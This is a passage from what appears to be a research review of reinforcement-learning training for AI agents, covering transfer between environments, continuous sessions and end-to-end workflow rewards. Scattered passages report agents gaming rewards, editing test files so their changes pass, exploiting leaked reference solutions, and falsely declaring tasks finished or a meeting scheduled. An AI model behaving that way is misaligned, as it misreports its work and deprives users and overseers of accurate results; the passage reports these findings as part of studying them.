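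Liu and colleagues propose two other properties. The first is the richness of state information, or how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measure by the average length of a description. This is about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and WebShop, 2,850 in ScienceWorld and 1,570 in ALFWorld. The second is planning complexity, which they measure by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50. The average is about 44 in Sokoban and ScienceWorld, 42 in ALFWorld and 34 in WebShop. Training in Sokoban and ScienceWorld did the least damage, and both environments are fairly high on both measures.

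With only four environments, many pairs of properties would fit the order equally well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". They ruled out one other explanation, that a model loses more ability in other environments because it learns more in the one it trains in. They trained a model in Sokoban for twice as long, until it had gained more there than the models trained in ALFWorld and WebShop had gained in theirs. It still kept more of its ability in other environments than those models did.

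**Adding irrelevant detail.** A better test changes one property and keeps the task the same. In about half of the training runs, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor in the kitchen that shows a shopping page, without changing the goal, the available actions or the reward. Scores in other environments were higher with the added detail in 11 of 15 comparisons, lower in 3 and unchanged in 1. A model trained in WebShop with the extra detail scored 25.8 per cent in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0 without it and 21.9 before any RL. That was the only comparison in which the model ended above its starting score, so the added detail usually made the loss smaller without producing a gain.

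This is causal evidence only about the amount of information, because Liu and colleagues did not vary planning complexity. It is consistent with the results from Nie and colleagues' table workflows, where models trained with only the relevant tables visible failed once all the tables were visible. Training on tasks whose folders hold only the necessary files may not prepare an agent for an ordinary office drive.

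**Reasoning before acting.** Step-by-step reasoning usually helped in unfamiliar environments, but its effect in the training environment was mixed. Starting from the version with SFT, a model trained in ALFWorld scored 30.5 per cent in WebShop with reasoning before each action and 1.0 per cent without. In the training environment, RL from the same starting version raised the WebShop score by 28.7 points with reasoning and 14.5 without, but raised the Sokoban score by 35.7 points with reasoning and 60.7 without. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model without reasoning can succeed through shortcuts that work only in its training environment. But they switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so some of the loss may come from having to act without reasoning in an unfamiliar environment. Reasoning also did not always help in unfamiliar environments. For example, models trained in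 WebShop did better at Sokoban without it.

**Preparation before RL.** The SFT stage, a form of mid-training, helped the agent keep its abilities in the environments the SFT data covered. After RL in Sokoban, the WebShop score of the version with SFT fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent, while the score of the version without SFT fell from 34.4 to 15.0. The effect reversed in Sokoban, which the SFT data did not cover. RL in WebShop lowered the Sokoban score of the version with SFT from 14.1 to 9.0 but left the other version at about 12.5. A developer who knows where an agent will work can therefore use this stage to protect its abilities there, though the agent may lose more ability in environments the data leave out.

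The choice of training tasks in this stage also matters. *State2State* (2026) trained a model to reach chosen states of the ScienceWorld environment instead of completing its human-written tasks. This prepared the model for ALFWorld better than the same number of training steps on those tasks.

### From office work to programming

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, make the strongest case for transfer between different kinds of work. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web browsing and files, but no software engineering.

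The untrained model rarely completed these tasks, even in four attempts, so Mehta and colleagues began with SFT. They had a stronger open model, Kimi K2.6, attempt the same 363 tasks, then trained the first model to imitate 3,000 of Kimi's best runs. Next, they trained it with RL on those tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed before and after both stages, or the overall score for benchmarks that use one.

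| Test | What it involves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | 40 more tasks from the same collection | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Tasks across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Work at a command line | 44.9 | 47.7 |

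The 17.5-point gain on held-out tasks is much larger than the others, as in Xi and colleagues' experiments, but scores on every outside benchmark also rose. SWE-Bench Pro is the most informative test because it has 731 tasks and shares little subject matter with the training. The 2.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to only two or three tasks.

Mehta and colleagues compared runs by the two versions of the model on the same tasks to find out what had changed. An AI system identified where the runs diverged, and the researchers checked its reports against the records. They report that the trained model was better at setting accurate intermediate goals, gathering the information the task depended on, keeping to the original requirements while fixing a local problem, and checking its results against suitable evidence.

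Two of the examples involve mistakes that would ruin a quarterly report. In one task, the model had to plan a schedule using only courses at a certain level. The untrained version noted the rule, broke it while correcting an excess of credits, and then declared the schedule valid. In the other, the model had to compile a library catalogue. The untrained version produced a partial file of 44 books, read the same file back, and declared the catalogue complete. The trained version compared two views of the source workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before continuing.

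These examples come mainly from tasks that the model failed before training and completed afterwards, so they can't show how common the improvements were or whether other habits got worse. Counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid that problem. After training, the model ran a formal software test in 73.3 per cent of runs, up from 37.5 per cent. The share of retrieved text that it had already seen fell from 22.5 to 14.3 per cent, and the average number of lines it added to a project fell from 416 to 112. So the habit of checking carried over from office work to code, but it may not explain the higher score. Testing nearly doubled while the share of tasks completed rose by 5.8 percentage points, and Yao and colleagues had found that rewarding an agent for verifying its work made it verify more often without solving more tasks.

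The new habits may also have come from the teacher. Kimi K2.6 is a capable agent, and a student that imitates 3,000 of its runs could pick up its way of working, including a readiness to test, whatever the runs are about. Mehta and colleagues did not evaluate the two stages separately, so it is unclear how much came from imitation and how much from RL on office tasks.

### When partial progress becomes the goal

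Mehta and colleagues first rewarded the model for the opening parts of a run, which ought to help when a model seldom reaches the end. The model learned to do well on those parts instead of completing the job, and they abandoned the scheme. Yao and colleagues' agent failed in a similar way when it passed a few tests and then declared itself finished. An agent rewarded for each finished table in a quarterly report would have the same incentive to polish the early tables and neglect the rest.

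The final scheme still gives partial credit, but only once, after the whole run. A run that meets eight of a grader's ten criteria earns 0.8. Runs that score below half can instead earn up to 0.4 for making tool calls, using several different tools and ending normally. These partial rewards made learning possible on many more tasks. In a trial with four attempts per task, 16.8 per cent of tasks had at least one completely successful attempt, but 82.7 per cent produced some reward.

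The effort reward makes the gains harder to interpret, because it directly taught the model to use tools and finish its runs. In an earlier evaluation of the same experiment, the model's success rate on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero to 16.5 per cent, and some of that rise could have come simply from the model starting to produce work that could be graded. The reward did not cover software tests or faithfulness to requirements, so it explains the changes in those areas less well.

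### Long tasks to other long tasks

A successful run on one of the 363 tasks typically takes 30 to 40 turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same trained model, maps one successful run as a tree of 53 goals and subgoals nested up to ten levels deep, with 42 tool calls. Each task starts afresh, as in any task bank, but later steps within a task depend on the agent's own earlier results.

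The experiment therefore shows that training on long tasks can transfer to long tasks in a different field. It doesn't show that practice on short tasks prepares a model for long ones, since Mehta and colleagues did not train a comparison model on short office tasks. Ritchie and colleagues believe that length and interdependence made the training transfer, but they state that this "remains a hypothesis".

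The study has other limitations. Mehta and colleagues carried out only one full training run, so nobody knows how much the gains would vary between runs. Their tasks reused some of Toolathlon's tool definitions, and Toolathlon results had influenced their choice of model and teacher, so the 9.6-point gain on Toolathlon is a weaker test of transfer. Further passes through the same 363 tasks made the model worse. All the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data and so benefits from evidence that it transfers.

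A newer experiment from the same company tests a larger change in length. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 separate programming tasks. They used only RL, with no teacher to imitate. The reward was the share of requested checks that a run passed, but it dropped to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before.

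The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. One of them, SWE-Marathon, requires building complete software systems, with up to ten hours per attempt. Some of its projects would take an expert as long as 400 hours. The training contained nothing of that size, yet the model completed 5 of the 20 projects, up from 1. This is the most direct evidence so far that practice on separate tasks can help with a whole project. However, the gain is only four projects in a single run, and they are in the same field as the training.

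On another benchmark, DeepSWE, the untrained model's median failed run passed 86 per cent of the checks for the requested feature. This suggests why such training might work, since a slightly more thorough model could finish many more tasks. After training, the median length of the model's DeepSWE runs fell from 150 steps to 98. On SWE-Marathon and one other benchmark, the trained model also improved under a harness that it had not trained with. However, *CoTrace* (2026) found that the gains of its trained models largely disappeared under an unfamiliar harness.

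### Generated task banks

People had to write the 363 office tasks, but a language model can write whole environments more cheaply. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,000 such environments, called Agent World Model, which cost about 57 dollars per hundred to build. For each one, GPT-5 started from a short description such as "an online shopping platform" and wrote ten tasks, a database, about 35 tools for reading and changing the database, and code to check the results. The environments are working programs, so when a tool call changes the database, later calls work with the changed data.

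RL in 526 of these environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on three benchmarks: from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, an earlier version of the function-calling benchmark; from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-Bench; and from 6.7 to 11.2 on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. Wang, Xu and colleagues had not designed the environments around any of these tests.

The variety of training environments mattered. A 4-billion-parameter model got much worse at the outside benchmarks after training in only 10 of the environments, but improved after training in 100 and again in 526. That may help explain the weak results of Xi and of Liu, whose models usually trained in one environment at a time. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found a benefit from variety. In all 21 settings it measured, adding environments helped more than adding tasks, and adding tasks helped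 more than collecting additional attempts.

However, training on many environments can raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another. EnvScaler, a separate collection of 191 generated environments, raised the 8B model's τ²-Bench score by more than Agent World Model did but lowered its BFCLv3 score from 53.8 to 36.8. Wang, Xu and colleagues suspect that some of EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with τ²-Bench.

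Training the 8B model on tool responses written by a language model, rather than produced by running a program, helped it little outside τ²-Bench. Poor simulation may be the reason. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used a model trained to simulate environments and reported gains of 4.3 points on one outside benchmark and 12.3 on another. The larger gain came from runs in which the researchers added difficulties that real systems rarely produce.

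Generated environments also helped a much larger model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. One stage was RL on about 2,000 tasks from Agent World Model, chosen because the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at them. This stage raised the model's score from 35.0 to 42.8 on MCP-Atlas, another tool-use benchmark, and from 74.0 to 83.8 on the retail part of τ²-Bench. Scores in mathematics, science and programming did not fall. The retail result is weaker evidence of transfer, because the model's earlier SFT data included data made for τ²-Bench-style tasks. A later stage on coding tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.2 points, but the finished model's score had returned to its level before that stage.

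These gains show that a model can learn to use unfamiliar tools by training on invented ones. It is less clear how far this extends to unfamiliar kinds of decisions. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) generated families of problems in which the agent has to discover hidden rules. Training raised scores by an average of 0.56 on new problems from the training families and by 0.63 on unseen families of a similar kind. The gains were only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of families that changed the structure of the decision or limited the agent's chances to experiment. The paper also tested the trained model on a simulated business that runs for 365 days, but the untrained model had already stayed solvent in four of five runs, which left little room for improvement in solvency.

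The most relevant result for long workflows is that Agent World Model's benefit shrank as tasks needed more tool calls. On BFCLv3, the 8B model gained 26.7 points on the shortest tasks, 15.3 on those of medium length and 1.1 on the longest. On τ²-Bench the gain fell less, from 9.3 points to 6.2 and then 4.5.

Length may not be the only cause. The scores for the longest BFCLv3 tasks match those for the benchmark's multi-turn category, so these tasks also differ in form from the shorter ones. During training, the agent saw only its three most recent turns, which gave it little reason to learn to use older information. The training tasks were also short. A strong agent needed a median of six steps to complete one, and the harness capped every run at 20.

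## Does practice on isolated tasks prepare an agent for a continuous session?

In almost all the training experiments described so far, the agent started each task with an empty conversation and clean files. In a continuous session, an office agent that has just collected the regional figures starts its next job with a long conversation history and its own scripts and notes on disk. Froger and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether skill at separate tasks carries over to these conditions. Two of the three leading models they tested kept nearly all of their average score, and the third lost about six points. A smaller model lost almost half of its score on programming tasks. Further practice on separate tasks did not help it, but practice in long sessions did.

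### The same tasks without the reset

Froger and colleagues used the tasks and graders of two existing benchmarks and changed only whether the agent began each task in a fresh session or continued from the previous task. In GAIA2, the agent is a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The study used 160 GAIA2 "Search" tasks, in which the agent finds information, and 95 "Execution" tasks, in which it changes something. It also used 420 issues in 11 real software projects from SWE-Bench Pro. In the continuous sessions, the agent worked through up to 20 GAIA2 tasks or 40 software issues in a row and kept its conversation and files. The sequential gap is the score in continuous sessions minus the score in fresh sessions, so a negative gap means the agent did worse in continuous sessions.

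More carries over from one task to the next in GAIA2 than in SWE-Bench Pro. The contents of GAIA2's simulated phone persist, so if the agent deletes an appointment by mistake, later tasks start without it. The researchers chose and ordered the tasks so that doing one correctly never makes a later one impossible, which meant dropping 65 Execution tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro, the harness restores the right version of the project's code before each issue and tells the agent it has done so. A bad repair therefore never affects the code for later issues, but the agent keeps the conversation in which it made the repair and any scripts in its home folder.

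The table gives each model's average success rate, in per cent, and the share of tasks it solved in every attempt. The models attempted each GAIA2 task five times and each software issue three times.

| Model | Test | Average, fresh | Average, sequence | Every attempt, fresh | Every attempt, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GAIA2 Search | 87.6 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| | GAIA2 Execution | 83.2 | 80.2 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
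| | SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA2 Search | 90.2 | 92.1 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| | GAIA2 Execution | 70.9 | 68.2 | 47.4 | 33.7 |
| | SWE-Bench Pro | 53.8 | 53.6 | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | GAIA2 Search | 81.3 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 42.5 |
| | GAIA2 Execution | 70.1 | 63.8 | 38.9 | 30.5 |
| | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.4 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 30.5 |

Across the three tests, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 1.7 points, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. DeepSeek's loss on Execution could be chance on its own, but its losses on the other two tests are larger than the margin of error. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the fresh-session scores, because GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek were less than a point apart on Execution and all three models were within four points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro.

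Outsiders do not know how developers trained Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models may have practised in long sessions, so these results do not show that practice on isolated tasks was enough for them. Froger and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have had different training on summarised histories, or may be worse at finding old information in a long conversation. On a test of retrieval from a million tokens, DeepSeek scored 83.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 92.9.

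The share of tasks solved in every attempt fell in eight of the nine cases, while the share solved at least once never changed by more than 2.6 points. Working in sequence therefore rarely made a task impossible for a model, but it made success less consistent. Some loss of consistency is to be expected, because fresh attempts at a task all start from the same state, whereas each sequential attempt follows a different history that can affect the outcome.

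However, the figures for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro are inconsistent. In sequence, it reportedly solved 60.2 per cent of the issues at least once and 36.9 per cent all three times. Even if it solved the remaining 23.3 per cent twice each, its average would be only 52.4 per cent, but the reported average is 53.6. If the 60.2 and 53.6 figures are right, it solved at least 40.4 per cent of the issues every time, and the drop was at most about 4 points instead of 7.6.

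### Less work and unchecked assumptions

In a continuous session, all three models, including the two whose averages barely changed, wrote 20 to 60 per cent less text per task and took 26 to 51 per cent fewer turns than on isolated tasks. On GAIA2 this began with the second task, when the context window was still far from full. On SWE-Bench Pro the models opened 24 to 32 per cent fewer files and started editing sooner.

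An agent that already knows a project needs to explore it less, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 skipped much of the exploration while losing almost no average accuracy. DeepSeek cut its output the most, by 60 per cent, and often made broad edits early. It also changed existing test files to fit its edits, doing so 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

On GAIA2, the agents increasingly wrote small Python programs to process data outside the conversation. One was the contacts script mentioned earlier, which would still give a correct answer whenever the right person was among the first 130 records. In another session, Opus 4.6 wrote a script that compared the number of contacts it had fetched with the total and kept fetching until they matched. It then searched the complete list for Swedish contacts under 40, which the phone's own tool could not do.

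In 1,574 sequential runs that used such scripts, the agents succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time when the script had a fixed limit and 86.7 per cent when it checked that it had everything. The comparison pools different models and tasks, so some of the difference may come from weaker models writing more of the scripts with fixed limits. Agents can also carry an improper shortcut from one task to the next in a continuous session. In an excluded pilot run, a misconfigured environment gave agents access to reference solutions, and those that discovered this in early tasks exploited it in later ones.

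In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide controlled evidence that success at earlier tasks makes agents check less. They built three small services, including a calendar, and had agents complete a task in one of them. In some runs, they then changed one detail without announcing it and gave the agent a second task of the same kind. In one run, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent could see the new name in the tool description but used the old one. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting.

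Some changes reversed the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest, and the documentation did not always explain it. In those cases, agents succeeded 63 per cent of the time with no experience of the service, 100 per cent with up-to-date experience and 23 per cent with outdated experience. When the documentation was complete, agents with no experience often looked up the answer, but experienced agents did so in at most 6 per cent of runs. Success following a change fell as experience increased, from 46 per cent after one earlier task to 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten.

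Telling agents to read back what they had stored, and correct it if necessary, raised their success rate from 46 to 91 per cent but required more than twice as many calls to the model. Xu and colleagues designed the changes to make old habits fail, so their figures don't measure how often such failures happen in real work. What their agents had learned was correct when they learned it, whereas the contacts script had a hidden flaw from the start. In both cases, though, an agent that had succeeded before did not check again.

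The SWE-Bench Pro test could not show how agents deal with faulty work left in place, because its harness restored the code each time. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task finished although hidden tests still failed. They gave five other agents the original request and the flawed work, with no hint that anything was wrong. On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, the agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 points lower than when they started the same tasks from clean code.

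The agents' ranking changed too. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 68.9 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks from a clean start and 15.4 per cent from the flawed work, while Qwen-3.8-Flash solved 51.1 and 30.6 per cent. All the agents inspected the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started again. When the first agent had missed a file that needed changing, the second usually missed it as well, although it often changed that file when it started from clean code. The later stages of a quarterly report can also start from flawed work. Li and colleagues only tested agents on another agent's work, and an agent might rely more or less on its own.

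### Why changing the context window did not help

Every model did worse in the SWE-Bench Pro sessions when given a larger context window. In the main experiment, the window held 200,000 tokens, and the harness summarised older history when the window was nearly full. The summaries could have lost something important, so Froger and colleagues repeated the sessions with a window of a million tokens, which kept nearly the whole history. GPT-5.4 fell 4.3 points below its fresh-session score, Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 and DeepSeek fell 15.1, and all three put even less work into each issue.

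Another test on GAIA2 used a small window of 32,000 tokens, which forced frequent summaries. The sequential gap shrank in several cases, but mainly because the fresh-session scores fell by 2 to 12 points. For example, DeepSeek's gap on Execution went from −6.3 to −1.7, while its score in sequence dropped from 63.8 to 56.7. Opus 4.6 was an exception on Search, where it did slightly better in sequence with the small window than with the large one. Two models wrote more text in sequence than in fresh sessions, apparently because they had to work out again what the summaries had left out.

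Summaries also partly reverse the drop in how much an agent writes per task in a long session. DeepSeek wrote 29 per cent as much text as in fresh sessions on the two software issues just before a summary, and 46 per cent as much on the two just after. The extra text did not measurably improve its success rate. A developer who adjusts the context window therefore has to balance the burden of a long history against the loss of useful knowledge. The experiments did not separate the effects of wrong beliefs, damaged data, poor summaries and reduced effort, which can all occur in the same run.

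### Training on the same tasks, with and without a history

Froger and colleagues then tested whether training could reduce the gap. They used Muse Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta with 30 billion parameters, and 9,600 tasks like those in GAIA2, written by people and set on the phones of invented users who do not appear in the test. They trained four versions of the model with RL on these same tasks:

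- **Single tasks.** Each task starts in a fresh session, as in an ordinary task bank.
- **Single tasks after a long history.** Each task starts after a recorded session of about 100,000 tokens.
- **Sequences without a history.** The model does six tasks in a row, starting from a fresh session.
- **Sequences after a long history.** The model does six tasks in a row after the recorded session. This is the full method, which they call sequential RL.

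The untrained model produced the recorded sessions and succeeded at only about a quarter of the tasks in them, so they contained many failures. Some also contained summaries of earlier conversation. The model did not learn to imitate these sessions, because training rewarded or penalised only what it wrote after them.

In the two versions with sequences, the reward for each task also depended on the tasks that followed. If r_i is the result of task i, its reward was

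R_i = 0.85 · r_i + 0.15 · (average of r over the later tasks in the run)

and the last task counted only its own result. The result r_i combined success or failure, with a weight of 0.85, and a partial score for making the right changes to the phone's data, with a weight of 0.15.

Suppose an agent writes a contacts script with a hidden limit during the first of six tasks. If the first task succeeds but the other five fail because of the script, the reward for the first task is 0.85. If the agent writes a complete script and all six tasks succeed, the reward is 1. In single-task training, either script would get a reward of 1, so training would not favour the complete one. The incentive from later tasks is mild, because each of the five adds only 0.03 to the first task's reward. An agent could therefore never gain by sacrificing the current task to help later ones.

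The next table gives average success rates for tasks run in fresh sessions and then for tasks run in sequence. None of the training tasks involved software engineering, and the SWE-Bench Pro test also used a different harness.

| Training | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 91.4 → 87.9 | 86.1 → 84.4 | 45.8 → 25.6 |
| Single tasks | 92.1 → 87.9 | 88.6 → 82.1 | 46.3 → 24.4 |
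| Single tasks after a long history | 92.8 → 92.1 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 47.6 → 41.3 |
| Sequences without a history | 92.8 → 90.1 | 88.2 → 85.1 | 47.6 → 36.9 |
| Sequences after a long history | 92.8 → 92.5 | 87.2 → 86.3 | 48.0 → 42.0 |

Ordinary single-task training did not measurably improve the model's performance in a continuous session. On GAIA2's Execution tasks, it raised the fresh-session score by 2.5 points and lowered the continuous-session score by 2.3, both within the margin of error. All the GAIA2 scores are too high to distinguish the methods well. The SWE-Bench Pro results are much clearer. The original model lost 20.2 points in the continuous session, and the full method recovered 16.4 of them, with gains in all 11 software projects.

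Single-task training may have failed partly because the model had little left to learn from the isolated tasks. Its average result on them rose only from 0.537 to 0.555 during training. The same tasks were much harder when they followed a long history, and there the average rose from 0.232 to 0.443. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's earlier training already included many assistant tasks on the simulated accounts of invented people, built on the same principles as GAIA2. The experiment therefore tests what *further* isolated practice adds for a model that has already had a lot of it. A model with more to learn from the tasks might transfer more of that learning to a long session.

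The model's earlier practice had still left it badly prepared for a continuous session. In fresh sessions it wrote about 19,600 tokens per software issue and spent 3.8 turns running tests, compared with 3,800 tokens and 1.1 turns when it worked through issues in sequence. As the sequence went on, it increasingly submitted no change at all, which accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the drop in its score. After the full training, it wrote 8,700 tokens per issue in sequence and spent 2.7 turns on tests. Its fresh-session score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by only about two points, so the training had hardly made it a better programmer and had mostly taught it to keep working properly on the twentieth or thirtieth issue.

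### What the long history and the sequences each contributed

When models did SWE-Bench Pro tasks in sequence, training on single tasks after a long recorded history raised the original model's score by 15.7 points. Training on sequences of six tasks without that history raised it by 11.3. Combining the two raised it by 16.4, far less than the sum of the separate gains, so the model seems to learn much the same thing from each. A sequence of six tasks creates a history too, though a shorter one. Once training included the long recorded history, using six tasks instead of one added only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error.

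Training on sequences did make the model more concise. When working through tasks in sequence, the fully trained model wrote 21 to 41 per cent less text and took 18 to 36 per cent fewer turns than the version trained on single tasks after a long history. Froger and colleagues did not penalise length in either case. One possible reason is that everything the model writes in a run of six tasks takes up space and attention in the tasks that follow, so long-windedness has a disadvantage that it doesn't have in single tasks.

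The reward for later tasks had at most a small effect. The fully trained model's sequential scores were 92.5 with it and 90.1 without it on Search, 86.3 and 84.6 on Execution, and 42.0 and 39.1 on SWE-Bench Pro. All three scores were higher with the reward, but the margins of error overlap, and Froger and colleagues call this limited evidence.

Such a reward probably matters more when an agent cannot do well without learning from earlier tasks. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a version of FrozenLake in which the agent is not told which direction each of four buttons moves it. The buttons work the same way for four games, and the agent can write itself a note after each. The reward for each game and each note depended partly on the results of later games. After training, the success rate had risen from 18 to 45 per cent in the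 first game and from 28 to 76 per cent in the fourth. The tasks in GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro have no hidden information like this to learn, because benchmark designers made each task solvable from scratch. Chen and colleagues warn that with tasks like that, training on sequences may amount to little more than training on one task at a time.

The most useful result for developers may be that training on single tasks placed after a long history worked almost as well as the full method. A company could keep its task bank and separate graders, and just stop starting every task from a clean state. That version took about 19,000 GPU-hours to train, compared with 15,000 for ordinary single-task training and 25,000 for the full method. At least for sessions of unrelated tasks, starting from a clean state seems to do more harm than grading each task separately.

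The evidence comes from one model, with a single training run reported for each method, and the margins of error do not include variation between training runs. Even after full training, the model still scored 6.0 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro when it worked through the issues in sequence than when it started each one fresh, a drop about as large as DeepSeek v4 Pro's. The share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell from 41.0 per cent when it started fresh to 28.8 per cent in sequence.

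### Tasks that belong together

Froger and colleagues joined independent tasks, so an agent could ignore its earlier work and still succeed, which would not be possible with a quarterly report. Two other benchmarks deliberately combine tasks.

ChainWorld groups desktop tasks into chains of two to four that could plausibly occur in one person's session, and sometimes one task produces a file that a later one uses. Siu and colleagues gave each chain to the agents in two ways. GPT-5.5 completed 15 per cent of the chains when it received all the tasks in one prompt and 31 per cent when it received them one at a time. When it received them one at a time, it succeeded at 63 per cent of the individual tasks. If failures at that rate were independent, it would complete about 27 per cent of the chains, so the 31 per cent score is not by itself evidence that chaining tasks makes them harder.

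Siu and colleagues did not test whether the agents would have done better than 63 per cent on the same tasks in fresh sessions. They did find signs of the loss of effort that Muse Glimmer showed. In a sample of failed chains where the tasks arrived one at a time, the main problem in 15 per cent was that the agent took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done. When all the tasks arrived together, the figure was 1 per cent.

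In MemoryArena, the tasks depend on each other much more strongly. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 701 jobs in shopping, group travel, web search, mathematics and physics, each split into several sessions. In a shopping job, the agent buys six products one after another, and each has to be compatible with the earlier ones, as a stand must be with a television. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its full history in its context, made 79 per cent of the purchases correctly but completed only 12 per cent of the jobs. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 24 per cent. In group travel, where each new traveller's wishes refer to other people's plans, the success rate was zero for all 13 combinations of model and memory system.

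Adding a separate memory system did not reliably help. It improved results in web search, where the histories were very long, but in shopping every such system did worse than the best models that just kept their history. He et al. suggest that one reason is that the agents and memory systems were not trained together, so the agents had never learned to query the memory systems for what they needed.

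Froger and colleagues tested their trained models on MemoryArena, where each task builds on the last, without any further training. The fully trained model solved 55 per cent of the physics problems, compared with 35 per cent for the original model and 25 per cent for the one trained on single tasks in fresh sessions. There are only 20 physics problems, so the gain over the original model is four problems. In group travel, the average share of the job completed also rose, from 3.1 to 10.3 per cent. The model trained on single tasks after a long history nearly matched the fully trained model on unrelated tasks, but it was not tested on MemoryArena, so it is unknown whether it would do as well on dependent tasks.

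## What does it take to train on whole workflows, and what does it add?

Training Muse Glimmer on single tasks placed after a long history was almost enough to prepare it for a session of unrelated jobs. The stages of a quarterly report, however, depend on each other. Developers don't usually start with the obvious preparation for this, which is to train the model on whole reports and reward the finished product. A model that is only fairly good at the separate stages hardly ever completes all of them in one run, so it has almost no successes to learn from, and each failed run may take hours.

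### The missing reward

Suppose that a workflow has 20 stages, that an agent completes each one with probability 0.7, and that it earns a reward only if all 20 are right. It succeeds with probability 0.7^20, or about once in 1,250 attempts. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.7^20)^8 ≈ 0.006

In more than 99 per cent of groups, every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The picture changes quickly as the agent gets better at the stages (all figures are percentages):

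| Success at each stage | Success at the whole workflow | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| 90 | 12.2 | 64.5 |
| 95 | 35.8 | 97.1 |

Raising the agent's success rate at each stage from 70 to 90 per cent makes a group of attempts with at least one success about a hundred times as common. Whether end-to-end training can start therefore depends on how well the agent performs the individual stages. Training on a task bank is a reasonable way to build that skill, even if it teaches the agent little about connecting the stages.

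The calculation assumes that stages succeed or fail independently. Motwani and colleagues' models did much worse on chained problems than independence would imply, while an agent that repairs its own mistakes would do better. A developer can also give credit for partial progress, so that failed runs still produce a training signal. But the model may then learn to do the opening parts well instead of finishing, as Mehta and colleagues' model did.

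Training is also harder because an attempt that fails only at the last of the 20 stages is penalised for the other 19 as well. Kim and colleagues suspected that penalising correct steps in this way made training on long puzzles unstable.

### An early case: AppWorld

Rewarding a complete job is easier when the job is fairly short. AppWorld is a simulated collection of everyday apps in which, as *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes it, an agent writes and runs Python code for dozens of turns before tests check the final state of the apps. In 2025 Kevin Chen and colleagues trained agents there with an RL method called LOOP. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same method, explains that LOOP compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

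A_i = R_i − (average reward of the other attempts)

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets about −0.14. If all eight fail, every advantage is still zero, so training with LOOP requires an occasional success. When attempts are slow, it helps that LOOP lets a developer use each batch for several updates, within a limit on how far the model may drift from the version that produced the batch.

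The agents in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* earned a reward equal to the share of tests they passed, but a task counted as complete only if they passed every test. *Explore More, Drift Less* argues that RL that rewards only the outcome can be enough in AppWorld. It also points out that an environment offers a limited number of tasks that a program can check, so training has to reuse them many times.

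### Slow runs and uncertain grades

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model on much longer work. The agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes code that reproduces it, which can take about 12 hours. At one success in 1,250 attempts, 12-hour runs would take about 15,000 hours of running time per success. Liu and colleagues judged RL on full runs infeasible.

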